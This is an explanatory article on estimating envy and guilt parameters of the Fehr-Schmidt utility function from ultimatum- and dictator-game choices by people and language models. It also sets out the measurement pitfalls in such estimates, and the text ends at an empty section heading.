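# Inequity aversion estimated from ultimatum-game play in language models, and how framing changes the estimates

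## The ultimatum game and the utility function fitted to it

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, the pie (P), with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both collect the proposed amounts. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Werner Güth and two students ran the first such experiment and published it in 1982, and economists have used the game ever since to study how far people care about fairness as well as money. To measure that concern, they commonly use a utility function that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999 in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. It has two parameters, one for the dislike of having less than the other player and one for the dislike of having more. Since 2024, researchers have also fitted this function to the answers of large language models and interpreted the results as a measure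 of how much weight a model gives to what others get.

### The rules and the selfish prediction

If both players want only money for themselves, one can solve the game by working backward from the responder's choice. The responder accepts any positive offer because it beats nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers the smallest positive amount possible and keeps the rest. Güth and Kocher point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (2013) that other equilibria exist in a weaker sense. For example, a responder might vow to refuse anything under half, and a proposer who believed the vow would offer half. But a selfish responder who received a low offer would not keep the vow, because refusing would cost them money.

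The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the power to reject. The proposer, now called the dictator, decides the split, and the other player must accept it. A selfish dictator keeps everything. Because the other player can't reject the split, experimenters often run both games to help separate generosity from fear of rejection.

### What people do

People don't play either game this way. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40.4 per cent of the pie and a mean rejection rate of 16.2 per cent. Results varied a good deal. The mean offer was 26 per cent among 21 participants in Peru and 51 per cent among 11 in Japan.

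The most common offer is half, a finding Güth and Kocher describe as extremely robust. Offers above half are rare. In a typical laboratory experiment, reported in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had proposers divide £20. The mean offer was 40 per cent, and 48 per cent of proposers offered exactly half. About 11 per cent offered nothing or £1, as predicted for selfish players.

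Responders often refuse offers below about 20 per cent of the pie. The refusal rate is harder to estimate because proposers seldom make such offers, which account for 3.8 per cent of the 875 observations in the studies that Fehr and Schmidt tabulate. Güth and Kocher say that acceptance rates fall quickly towards zero below 20 per cent, while the meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations* reports only that a majority of responders refuse at that level. To get more data on low offers, many experimenters ask responders in advance for a minimum acceptable offer, written s, or for an answer to every possible offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders who commit in advance are less willing to accept, and that proposers in such studies offer more.

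People give less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, but most still give something. In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both games for real money and found significantly different outcomes. About 20 per cent of their dictators gave nothing, 60 per cent gave something but less than half, and 20 per cent gave half.

### The Fehr-Schmidt utility function

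Fehr and Schmidt wanted one simple account of these results and of others, such as markets in which the same sort of people seem perfectly selfish. They supposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes and will give up money to reduce the inequality. Take two players, i and j, who receive the amounts x_i and x_j. Player i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α · max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β · max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The expression starts with player i's own money. The next term subtracts α max(x_j − x_i, 0), so player i loses α units of utility for each unit of money by which the other player is ahead. The last term subtracts β for each unit by which player i is ahead. At most one of these penalties can apply at a time. α is called the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter, but the function does not assume that players feel either emotion.

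Suppose both players have α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, and the proposer offers $2 out of $10. The gap is $6. The proposer is ahead and has a utility of 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.5. The responder is behind and has 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Rejection leaves both with nothing and no gap, hence a utility of zero, so this responder prefers to refuse $2. The same arithmetic for other divisions gives:

| Proposer / responder | Proposer's utility | Responder's utility |
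|---|---|---|
| $10 / $0 | 7.5 | −5 |
| $8 / $2 | 6.5 | −1 |
| $7 / $3 | 6 | 1 |
| $5 / $5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rejection | 0 | 0 |

The responder's answer changes somewhere between $2 and $3. In the proposer's column, utility rises with every dollar kept, despite some guilt, so this proposer would give nothing as a dictator. Giving a dollar away costs $1 and narrows the lead by $2, so it raises utility only if 2β exceeds 1. In a dictator game the function therefore predicts a gift of either nothing (β below 0.5) or exactly half (β above 0.5), which is contradicted by the 60 per cent of dictators who gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged this and attributed it to the function's linearity, which they had chosen for simplicity. They noted that a curved guilt term would allow intermediate gifts.

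Fehr and Schmidt also put limits on the parameters. β may not exceed α, which excludes anyone who minds being ahead more than being behind. Their evidence for this limit came from an earlier study in which subjects ranked divisions between themselves and another person. The subjects disliked a disadvantage strongly and an advantage much less. β also may not be negative, which excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist but left them out because they would have almost no effect on the equilibria of the games in question. β must be below 1 because at β = 1 a player who is ahead would be willing to burn a dollar just to shorten the lead by a dollar, which they thought very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. A responder with α = 4 would give up a dollar to reduce the payoff of the player who is ahead by $1.25, and they thought some people's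 behaviour in bargaining experiments pointed to values that high.

Neither parameter measures kindness in the ordinary sense. A high α, for example, makes a player more willing to destroy the other player's money. The function also can't explain why a proposer would offer more than half, because each dollar beyond the equal split costs the proposer money and increases inequality in the responder's favour. This limitation hardly matters for people, but it matters more for language models, some of which gave away well over half of the pie in Araujo and Uhlig's (2026) *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*

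The function is also outcome-based, a term that Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) use in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* for utility functions that depend only on who the players are and what each is paid. If the function described a player completely, rewording the instructions without changing the payoffs would not affect the player's choices.

### Inferring a preference from choices

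Economists can't observe α or β directly, so they infer them from people's choices, an approach known as revealed preference. A responder who refuses $2 out of $10 prefers both players getting nothing to getting $2 while the proposer gets $8. Under the utility function, that refusal implies that α is above one-third. Narrowing the range further requires more choices.

Inferring a utility function from someone's choices requires those choices to be consistent. No utility function fits a person who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and a trading partner could take money from that person by charging a small fee for each trade around the cycle. Blanco and colleagues report that Andreoni and Miller tested people for this kind of consistency in 2002, using dictator games in which the cost of giving varied, and that most subjects passed.

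The closest test in language models concerns financial risk rather than fairness. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently, but changing an option's position in the list could change the value a model attached to it, and adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The order of preferences was more stable than their strength, which is a problem for estimating a parameter like α because α measures strength.

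Buchanan and Foster also show why economists find it natural to apply the method to language models. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score and then drawing one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. If the model must answer A or B, the odds of A against B are exp((u_A − u_B)/τ), where u_A and u_B are the two scores and τ, the temperature, sets the amount of randomness. This is the form of a random-utility model, in which choices follow utility plus random noise, so that better options are chosen more often but not always. Economists have to estimate these scores for people from many choices, but they can read them directly in a model whose internals are open to inspection. The formula holds for any scores, so whether they behave like the utilities of a single stable chooser still has to be tested.

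The practical reason for trying is that people now let language models negotiate, advise and buy on their behalf, and no one can spell out in advance how to settle every trade-off. When the instructions don't cover a trade-off, the model's default settles it. Buchanan and Foster make this argument about risk, and it applies just as well to a model that bargains over a price and has to decide how much to leave for the other side.

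The player's own money, x_i, is still hard to interpret when the player is a language model. One of the prompts that Araujo and Uhlig used gives the model $10 "to distribute between yourself and another artificial intelligence model". The $10 doesn't exist, and the model would have nowhere to keep it and nothing to spend it on. The experimenters also cleared the model's context after each answer, so it kept no record of its winnings. An estimate of α or β from such answers describes how the text varies with the numbers in the prompt, which is a weaker finding than a person's willingness to lose $2 out of spite. It can still be worth knowing, because the same text may move real money once someone connects the model to a bank account.

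Pay also affects how people play. When Forsythe and colleagues repeated their experiments, the ultimatum results were the same only if the players played for money. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded studies with hypothetical money, so the human average of 40 per cent, the usual yardstick for a language model's offers, comes entirely from people playing for real money.

### What an offer can express

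A proposer who offers $4 out of $10 may dislike being $10 ahead of the other player, or may only fear rejection. To fit the human evidence, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30 per cent of responders accept any offer, 30 per cent require at least a quarter of the pie, 30 per cent at least a third, and the last 10 per cent at least four-ninths. Against this population, a purely selfish proposer does best by offering a third. Nine in ten responders accept, and the proposer earns 60 per cent of the pie on average, compared with 45 per cent from offering a quarter and 30 per cent from offering nothing. According to Güth and Kocher, the rejections recorded in experiments make the most profitable offer higher still, around 40 per cent or half. The typical human offer is therefore about what a selfish proposer who knew the rejection rates would make.

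Still, people are not simply egoists, since some dictators gave money away when they had no refusal to fear. Capraro and colleagues also cite studies in which proposers offered more than they thought the responder would require. That evidence is harder to interpret than the dictator results, because a cautious proposer might add a margin for safety. People seem to act on both motives, but we cannot tell from an offer alone how much each contributes.

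Or the proposer may be following a norm. *Social preferences across different populations* points out that an offer of 30 per cent looks greedy where people expect half and generous where they expect a tenth. The share people consider proper also depends on where the money came from. Equal splits are typical when the money is a windfall. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, then offered around a third of the money and rarely half.

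A language model may recognise the ultimatum game from its training text and reproduce the usual answer. The game is among the most written-about experiments in economics; Güth and Kocher counted more than 24,000 search results for it in 2013. Araujo and Uhlig call this behaviour "parrot mode" and conclude, from the reasons the models gave for their offers, that it plays little or no part. This evidence is weak, because a model can repeat a learned answer without mentioning where it came from. An offer made to avoid rejection also depends on the model's forecast of what the responder will do, which may be wrong. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, make the same point about cooperation, which may come from concern for the other player, the hope of a return, or a mistaken picture of the opponent.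 If a model offers half because it overestimates the chance that the responder will reject less, a Fehr-Schmidt fit would give it a high guilt parameter.

The explanations predict different behaviour when the game changes. If the responder can't reject, an offer made out of fear of rejection should collapse, while one made out of concern for the responder should not. A memorised answer might survive that change but disappear when the same payoffs are described as a currency trade, because the model no longer recognises the ultimatum game.

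## The envy parameter: what refusals reveal

A responder knows the offer and the payoff from accepting or refusing it, while a proposer has to guess which offers the responder will accept. Economists therefore estimate the envy parameter, α, from responders, using the minimum acceptable offer, s. The calculation is the same whether people refuse out of envy or to retaliate.

### From a threshold to a value of α

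Suppose the proposer offers s out of a pie P, and s is less than half. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets P − s and is ahead by P − 2s, so the responder's utility is s − α(P − 2s). Refusing gives a utility of zero. A responder whose minimum is exactly s finds the two equally good:

s − α(P − 2s) = 0, and therefore α = s / (P − 2s)

The numerator is the money the responder loses by refusing, and the denominator is the gap that the refusal removes. So α is the most the responder will pay for each dollar of gap removed. Someone with a threshold of $3 out of $10 is just willing to give up $3 to remove a gap of $4, or 75 cents per dollar. On a $10 pie the formula gives:

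| Minimum acceptable offer | Gap | α |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $8 | 0.125 |
| $2 | $6 | 0.33 |
| $3 | $4 | 0.75 |
| $4 | $2 | 2 |
| $4.50 | $1 | 4.5 |
| $4.90 | $0.20 | 24.5 |

As s approaches $5, α grows without limit. At $5 the two shares are equal, so no value of α would make a responder refuse. Above $5 the formula no longer applies, because the responder would get more than the proposer and β would matter instead.

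The estimate of α depends only on the refusal threshold as a share of the pie, so a threshold of £6 out of £20 gives α = 0.75, just as $3 out of $10 does. Solving the formula for the threshold gives s = αP / (1 + 2α), so a responder with α = 0.5 should refuse any offer below a quarter of the pie.

### Why averages of α mislead

Raising a threshold from $1 to $1.10 on a $10 pie adds 0.016 to α, while raising it from $4.50 to $4.60 adds 1.25, about 78 times as much. A few responders who accept only offers of nearly half or more can therefore dominate the average α.

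In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, the thresholds of zero, a quarter, a third and four-ninths of the pie convert to α values of 0, 0.5, 1 and 4. The average α is 0.85, and nearly half of that comes from the top tenth of responders. But the average threshold is 22 per cent of the pie, which converts to an α of 0.39. An α of 0.85 corresponds to a threshold of 31 per cent, and 60 per cent of the population have a threshold lower than that.

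This affects comparisons with language models. A model that refuses anything under a quarter of the pie has the same threshold as the median person in this population, yet its α of 0.5 looks well below the human average. Comparing medians, or the thresholds themselves, avoids the problem. Blanco and colleagues mostly used tests that depend only on how subjects rank by α, so the distances between the high values didn't affect those tests.

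### How experimenters find the threshold

The most natural method is to let the responder answer one real offer, but one answer gives only one inequality. Accepting $4 out of $10 shows that α is at most 2, and accepting half shows nothing about α. In a laboratory game that Chen and Schonger (2023) ran for *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, more than 80 per cent of offers were 40 or 50 per cent of the pie, so most real offers are of little use for estimating α. Other games can also produce too few useful responses. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct response method*, cite an experiment with 66 pairs in which only five first movers passed the decision to the second mover.

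Asking for a decision on every possible offer solves this. The threshold then lies between the highest refused offer and the lowest accepted one, so larger steps between offers leave more uncertainty about α. On a £20 pie with £1 steps, someone who refuses £5 and accepts £6 has an α between 0.5 and 0.75. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a data set of answers from over 2,000 people, includes an ultimatum game with a $5 pie and whole-dollar offers, so the only positive offers below half are $1 and $2. A person who refuses $1 and accepts $2 could have any α from one-third to 2, and a person who refuses $2 could have any α of 2 or more.

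Experimenters can also ask directly for the minimum offer a responder would accept. The answer can be as precise as the units allow, but the question assumes a single threshold. A responder who would refuse $2, accept $3 and refuse $4 still has to name one number. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked four models this question with a $100 pie. GPT-4o answered $1 in all 100 runs, which the formula converts to an α of about 0.01. The researchers also replaced the open question with a list of options in $5 steps. Across five decisions in several games, the change of format significantly altered 55 per cent of the results. GPT-4o's answer of $1 isn't on such a list, and the nearest options, $0 and $5, correspond to α values of 0 and 0.056.

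It is unclear whether these methods find the same threshold in people. Chen and Schonger randomly assigned 418 people to different methods. After allowing for the size of the offer, responders who faced a real offer were 18 percentage points more likely to accept than those who answered in advance. Those who stated a minimum were about 4 points less likely to accept than those who decided on every offer. Earlier evidence was mixed. Brandts and Charness found no difference between real and advance decisions in 16 of 29 comparisons, which covered many kinds of game. The largest test, *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), had over 8,000 participants and found that answering in advance did not change how often people refused unfair offers but reduced refusals of fair ones, which the researchers interpreted as fewer mistakes. This is stronger evidence than Chen and Schonger's on whether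 people refuse a given unfair offer, but the simplified game had only two choices, so it couldn't show whether the exact threshold moves. Comparisons between people and models are safest when both face the same method.

An experimenter can present a language model with every possible offer as a real one, each in a fresh conversation, and repeat it many times. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, sampled each answer 100 times and defined the threshold as the smallest offer that a model accepted more than half the time. This definition fits a random-utility model, in which acceptance and refusal are equally likely only when they have equal utility. But it ignores how sharply the acceptance rate changes between offers. A model that never accepts $2 and always accepts $3 gets the same threshold as one whose acceptance rate rises only from 45 to 55 per cent between those offers.

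### Responders whose answers don't determine α

A responder who accepts every offer, including an offer of nothing, never reaches a point of indifference. This behaviour fits an α of zero, since a selfish player offered $0 gets nothing either way. It also fits any negative α, which would mean that the responder likes the other player to be ahead. Blanco and colleagues had nine such responders among the 61 people they analysed, and recorded α as zero for all nine.

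At the other extreme, eight people refused every offer below half of the £20 pie. Because they refused £9, their α is at least 4.5, but their answers set no upper limit. Statisticians call such observations censored. Blanco and colleagues recorded these people as 4.5, an arbitrary choice with a large effect on the average. Placing the threshold at £9.50, halfway between the refused £9 and the accepted £10, would have given each of them an α of 9.5 and raised the average for the whole sample by about 0.66.

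Some people have no single switching point. Blanco and colleagues dropped 11 of their 72 subjects because their answers switched back and forth, either in the ultimatum game or in the separate game that measured guilt. Seven of the remaining subjects refused some offers above half. Taken literally, these refusals mean they would give up money to avoid being ahead, but Blanco and colleagues considered them cheap talk, since hardly anyone could expect to receive such an offer.

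Language models show the same problems in more extreme forms. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave twelve open-weight models nine fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Mistral-7B's threshold was 50, so, as with Blanco's eight subjects, we know only that its α is at least 4.5. Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma2-9B refused essentially every offer, including an equal split, which no value of α can explain. LLaMa 2 13B, tested by Ross and colleagues, also refused every offer, although it had passed a test of calculating both players' payoffs. They reported its α as too large to plot, but even an arbitrarily large α can't explain refusing half.

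Bin Tareaf also ran a version in which refusing gave the responder 40 points, so a responder who cared only about its own points would refuse anything under 40. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points in place of a guaranteed 40, so its acceptances in the ordinary game may not mean that its α is zero. Phi-3 and Llama-3.1 refused too rarely and too erratically in the new version for Bin Tareaf to locate a threshold. Only R1-Distill, a small reasoning model, had a threshold of 40. Bin Tareaf concludes that a threshold is evidence of something like a preference only if it moves when the incentive does. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and larger models may do better, but the test would be worth running on any model before fitting α to its answers.

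### The whole-dollar problem

Even a perfectly consistent responder can get the wrong α if the pie is small and offers must be in whole dollars. Take a responder who refuses $0 and accepts any positive offer, as someone interested only in money might. The lowest offer this responder accepts is $1 whatever the size of the pie, so the formula gives 1 / (P − 2):

| Pie | α from the lowest accepted offer ($1) | α from the midpoint ($0.50) |
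|---|---|---|
| $2 | undefined | 0.500 |
| $3 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| $4 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| $5 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| $6 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| $7 | 0.200 | 0.083 |
| $8 | 0.167 | 0.071 |
| $9 | 0.143 | 0.063 |
| $10 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| Average, $3 to $10 | 0.340 | 0.114 |

The average α of 0.34, which looks like moderate envy, contradicts the answers that produced it. A responder with that α would refuse both $1 and $2 out of $10, but this one accepts both. The estimates also fall from 1 to 0.125 as the pie grows, which a researcher could mistake for an effect of higher stakes.

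This matters because Ross and colleagues used pies of $2 to $10 and whole-dollar offers, put the lowest accepted offer into the formula, and described no correction. They resampled the answers to measure uncertainty, but every resample has the same $1 steps, so this captures only the randomness in a model's replies. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used the same pies and reported an α of about 0.454 for a model they describe as accepting any positive offer.

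The error arises because the true threshold can lie anywhere between the highest refused offer and the lowest accepted one, and the formula uses the top of that range. Blanco and colleagues used the midpoint, subtracting 50 pence from the lowest accepted offer. For the responder in the table, this cuts the average from 0.34 to 0.11. The average stays above zero because a selfish responder's true threshold is at the bottom of the range.

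The midpoint works better for responders with higher thresholds. For example, a responder who accepts 30 per cent or more of any pie has a true α of 0.75. With whole-dollar offers and pies of $3 to $10, using the lowest accepted offer gives an average estimate of 1.46. That average leaves out the $4 pie, where the lowest accepted offer is exactly half and the formula fails. Using the midpoint gives an average of 0.78 over all eight pies.

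Another approach uses all the pies together instead of averaging separate estimates. Each refusal sets a lower limit on α and each acceptance an upper limit. The 30 per cent responder refuses $2 out of $7 and accepts $3 out of $10, so α is between 0.67 and 0.75. For the responder who takes any positive offer, the limits are 0 and 0.125. The limits can also contradict each other. A responder who insists on $2 whatever the pie refuses $1 out of $3, so α must be at least 1, but accepts $2 out of $10, so α must be at most one-third. No single α fits that responder, and averaging over the pies would hide the contradiction.

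## The guilt parameter: what offers leave undetermined

The guilt parameter, β, applies to a player who is ahead, usually the proposer in the ultimatum game. But an offer depends on both β and the proposer's forecast of what the responder will accept, and a researcher who sees only the offer can't separate the two.

Responders are ahead only when they get more than half, and even then their answers reveal little about β. A responder offered $7 out of $10 leads by $4, so their utility is 7 − 4β and refusing makes sense only if β exceeds 1.75. Even refusing the whole $10 requires a β above 1. Fehr and Schmidt allow no β that high, so under their model responders should accept every offer above half. In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, however, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) ran the game over the internet with a representative sample of the Dutch population,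 and 145 of their 335 responders accepted offers in a middle range but refused the highest ones. Earlier studies that they cite explain such refusals partly by social norms, such as a fear of losing face.

### How beliefs and guilt produce the same offer

Suppose the proposer offers s out of a pie P and believes that the responder will accept with probability p(s). Refusal gives a utility of zero, so the proposer's expected utility is

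p(s) × [P − s − β(P − 2s)]

Each extra dollar offered changes the part in square brackets by 2β − 1. If β is above 0.5, this change is positive, so the proposer would raise the offer to half even if the responder were certain to accept less. The risk of refusal is another reason to offer half. Offering more than half costs the proposer money and leaves them with less than the responder, and Fehr and Schmidt show that the responder already accepts half. If β is below 0.5, the part in brackets shrinks as the offer rises while the chance of acceptance grows, so the best offer depends on how fast that chance grows.

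Take a $10 pie and a proposer who holds the beliefs in the second column:

| Offer | Believed chance of acceptance | Expected utility, β = 0 | Expected utility, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| $2 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| $3 | 0.60 | 4.20 | 3.24 |
| $4 | 0.85 | **5.10** | 4.42 |
| $5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | **5.00** |

A selfish proposer narrowly prefers to offer $4 when they believe the responder will accept it with probability 0.85. If that probability drops to 0.80, the expected payoff from offering $4 falls to $4.80, and the same proposer offers $5 instead. A proposer with β = 0.4 also offers $5, even with the original beliefs. An equal split can therefore come from considerable guilt or from slightly more pessimism about whether the responder will accept less.

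Knowing the proposer's beliefs exactly may still not narrow β much. With the original beliefs, the proposer switches from $4 to $5 where 0.85(6 − 2β) = 5, at a β of about 0.06. An offer of $4 would put β between zero and 0.06, but an offer of $5 would fit anything from 0.06 up to 1. If the beliefs are unknown, an offer of $4 shows only that β is no higher than 0.5, and an offer of $5 shows nothing about β. For example, a proposer with β = 0.4 would also offer $4 if they thought the responder 97 per cent likely to accept it.

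The same problem arises with other utility functions. Castillo, Cross and Freer credit the economist Charles Manski with the general point that a person's decision rule can't be identified separately from their beliefs. Researchers usually get around this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that subjects' beliefs match how others really behave. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* objects that subjects would then already have to know what the researcher is trying to learn, which is how the different types of people are distributed. Without the assumption, its method generally gives bounds on that distribution instead of a single answer. A bound of this kind also exists for β in the ultimatum game. Anyone who offers less than half has a β of at most 0.5, so the share of people with a higher β can't exceed the share who offer half.

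### Fehr and Schmidt's three intervals

Fehr and Schmidt did derive β from ultimatum offers, by assuming that proposers know the distribution of responders' thresholds. In their assumed population, nine in ten responders accept a third of the pie and all accept four-ninths. As a fraction of the pie, an offer of a third is worth 0.9(2/3 − β/3), or 0.6 − 0.3β, to the proposer, and an offer of four-ninths is worth 5/9 − β/9. The two are equal at β = 0.235. Lower offers are never best, which leaves three cases:

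| β | Best offer | Observed offers matched to it | Value assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.235 | One-third | Under 40 per cent of the pie, made by 30 per cent of proposers | 0 |
| 0.235 to 0.5 | Four-ninths | From 40 per cent to just under half, made by 30 per cent | 0.25 |
| Above 0.5 | Half | Half, made by 40 per cent | 0.6 |

Given the assumed beliefs, the offers determine the share of people in each interval of β, but not where people are within it. Fehr and Schmidt's values give an average β of 0.315, but the average would be 0.27 if everyone were at the bottom of their interval and 0.62 if everyone were at the top. The 40 per cent with a β above 0.5 is also the largest share that the offers allow, and it is right only if nobody offers half out of fear of refusal.

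Fehr and Schmidt wanted to know whether one population of types could account for behaviour in several different games, and they called their test crude. In *On Inequity Aversion*, a reply to Binmore and Shaked, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) said they had never claimed that the ultimatum data identified a single distribution. They had chosen a simple one from the many that would have fitted, because a tractable model makes definite predictions that experiments can refute. In three later papers about contracts they simplified further, to 60 per cent of people with α and β of zero and 40 per cent with α = 2 and β = 0.6. They lowered β for the group in the middle interval from 0.25 to zero because four types made the mathematics tedious. Such simplification is reasonable when the aim is to explain broad patterns across games, but it would be a poor way to measure one person or one language model.

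Blanco and colleagues, who did want to measure individuals, give three reasons for not using ultimatum offers. One is that offers depend on what proposers believe responders will accept. Another is that a few demanding responders can make an equal split the best offer for every proposer, and offers then carry no information about β. On their £20 pie, a selfish proposer who offers £9 keeps £11 if the responder accepts, so the offer beats a certain £10 only if more than 91 per cent of responders would accept it. Eight of their 61 subjects refused £9, so 87 per cent accepted it and the expected payoff from offering it was £9.56. A proposer who knew this would offer £10 whatever their β.

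Their remaining reason is that offers give only three coarse intervals even when the method works. The boundaries of those intervals also depend on the assumed responders. Suppose the most demanding tenth of Fehr and Schmidt's population insisted on half instead of four-ninths. Four-ninths would then never be the best offer for anyone with a positive β. Proposers would offer a third if β were below one-third and half if it were above. An equal split would therefore indicate a β above one-third, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's calculation puts it above 0.5.

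### Why the ordinary dictator game gives only one cut-off

In the dictator game, the recipient can't reject the split, so beliefs about acceptance don't affect the choice. But the total is fixed, so each dollar given narrows the dictator's lead by $2, and removing a dollar of the gap always costs 50 cents. β is the most that a player who is ahead will pay to remove a dollar of the gap, so the dictator's choice shows only whether β is more or less than 50 cents.

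This is also why the linear function can't produce a gift of 30 per cent. With a $10 pie and β = 0.4, giving nothing has a utility of 6, giving $3 has 5.4 and giving $5 has 5. With β = 0.6, the same gifts have utilities of 4, 4.6 and 5. A gift of $3 maximizes utility only if β is exactly 0.5, when every gift from $0 to $5 has the same utility.

Restricting the choice to two options doesn't help. In a 1986 experiment cited by Blanco and colleagues, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had dictators choose between an equal split of 10 each and a split of 18 for themselves and 2 for the other person. The equal split costs the dictator 8 and removes a gap of 16, again half a unit of money per unit of gap. Under the linear function, the 76 per cent who chose the equal split had a β of at least 0.5, but their choice doesn't narrow the value any further.

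The curved guilt term that Fehr and Schmidt suggested can produce such gifts. For example, if the penalty were 0.0625 times the square of the lead, the best gift out of $10 would be $3. Bellemare and colleagues estimated a utility function that allowed for such a curve. They found no significant curvature in the dislike of being ahead, but they did find it in the dislike of being behind, which grew more slowly as the gap widened. Their model also included random noise, which could also explain the gifts. When β is close to 0.5, all gifts up to half are almost equally good, so a little noise is enough to spread choices among them. The model predicted that 10.7 per cent of dictators would give 300 points out of 1,000, and 10.8 per cent did.

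### The modified dictator game

To measure β more finely, an experimenter has to vary how much money a player gives up by choosing an equal split. Blanco and colleagues did this with a modified dictator game made up of 21 choices. One option was always £20 for the dictator and nothing for the other player. The other was an equal split, which rose from nothing each to £20 each in steps of £1. Most people keep the £20 at first and switch to the equal split once it is large enough.

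Let x be the amount each player gets in the equal split that the dictator finds exactly as good as keeping the whole pie. Keeping everything puts the dictator ahead by P, so its utility is P − βP. The equal split has no gap, so its utility is x. Setting them equal gives

P − βP = x, and therefore β = 1 − x/P

A dictator who is indifferent between £14 each and keeping £20 would give up £6 to remove a gap of £20, or 30 pence per pound, so β = 0.3. As with α, the formula divides the money given up by the gap removed. But each £1 change in x changes β by 0.05 anywhere on the list, so a few extreme people can't dominate the average as they can with α.

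In this formula, x is a point of indifference, not an offer. Substituting an ultimatum offer for x would wrongly give a generous proposer a lower β than a stingy one. This mistake matters for some published fits to language models.

The steps between choices leave a little uncertainty about β. Someone who keeps £20 when the alternative is £10 each, but takes £11 each, has a β between 0.45 and 0.5, and Blanco and colleagues recorded the midpoint. At the ends of the list, the answers give only a lower or an upper limit on β. Two people chose £0 each over £20 for themselves alone, which implies a β of at least 1. Six kept the unequal option even when the alternative was £20 each, so they refused to help the other player even at no cost to themselves. Their β may be negative, but Blanco and colleagues recorded it as zero.

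Blanco and colleagues prove that no structurally simpler list would measure the whole range of β from zero to 1. For example, a simpler list could compare a fixed equal split of £10 each with £18 for the dictator and a varying amount, y, for the other player. The dictator is indifferent between the two when β = 8/(18 − y). As y rises from zero to £10, this covers only values of β from 0.44 to 1, so the list couldn't distinguish a selfish dictator from one with a β of 0.4. To measure lower values, the list would also have to vary the dictator's own amount, which makes the choices harder to follow.

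The total payout changes along the list, so a dictator might choose the equal split because it creates more money. At £14 each, for example, the two players receive £28 between them, compared with £20 if the dictator keeps everything. Blanco and colleagues show that if a player also gains γ units of utility for each pound paid to either player, the game measures (β + γ)/(1 + 2γ) instead of β. Someone with no guilt and γ = 0.25 would be indifferent at £16.67 each and appear to have a β of 0.17. Blanco and colleagues point out that, with two players, the adjusted number still describes the person's choices correctly. Even so, "guilt" is a doubtful name for what the game measures.

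### Asking proposers what they expect

Another approach is to keep the ultimatum game and measure proposers' beliefs. Bellemare and colleagues had 377 proposers each make an offer, then asked them how many people out of 100 would accept each possible offer. The pie was 1,000 points, worth €10. None of the eight possible offers was an equal split, so proposers who wanted one had to offer slightly less or slightly more than half.

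The stated beliefs differed substantially from what responders did. To see how much this mattered, Bellemare and colleagues estimated their model once with the stated beliefs and once on the assumption that proposers knew the true acceptance rates. They then used each version to predict the gifts of a separate group of dictators:

| Gift out of 1,000 points | Actual dictators | Predicted, using stated beliefs | Predicted, assuming correct beliefs |
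|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.3% | 6.9% | 67.1% |
| 450 | 51.1% | 44.2% | Almost none |

The same ultimatum offers thus implied very different amounts of guilt. The true acceptance rates may explain why, since only 32 per cent of responders accepted 300 points but 93 per cent accepted 450. A selfish proposer who knew this would offer 450, so a model that assumes proposers know these rates can explain that offer with little guilt. It can't easily explain why 53 per cent of proposers offered 550, because at the true rates 450 is the better offer for anyone with a β below 1.

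Asking proposers about their beliefs also creates problems. Bellemare and colleagues asked some proposers how many responders would accept an offer and others how many would reject it. The first group gave lower acceptance rates than the second group's answers implied, although the difference was small for offers near half. Proposers answered after making their offers so that the question couldn't influence the offer, but some may have adjusted their stated beliefs to justify what they had done. Proposers who were more optimistic about acceptance also minded being behind less. Treating stated beliefs as independent of preferences would therefore bias the estimates, so Bellemare and colleagues had to model the two together.

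Offers also depend on the proposer's attitude to risk, which a researcher would not learn even by measuring the proposer's beliefs perfectly. In the example with the $10 pie, the selfish proposer offered $4 because an 85% chance of keeping $6 is worth slightly more on average than a certain $5. Suppose instead that a selfish proposer dislikes risk and values money by its square root. The offer of $4 is then worth 0.85 × √6, or 2.08, and the offer of $5 is worth √5, or 2.24. This proposer offers $5 even though its β is zero, and a researcher who assumed indifference to risk would conclude that β was above 0.06.

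### Comparing ultimatum and dictator offers

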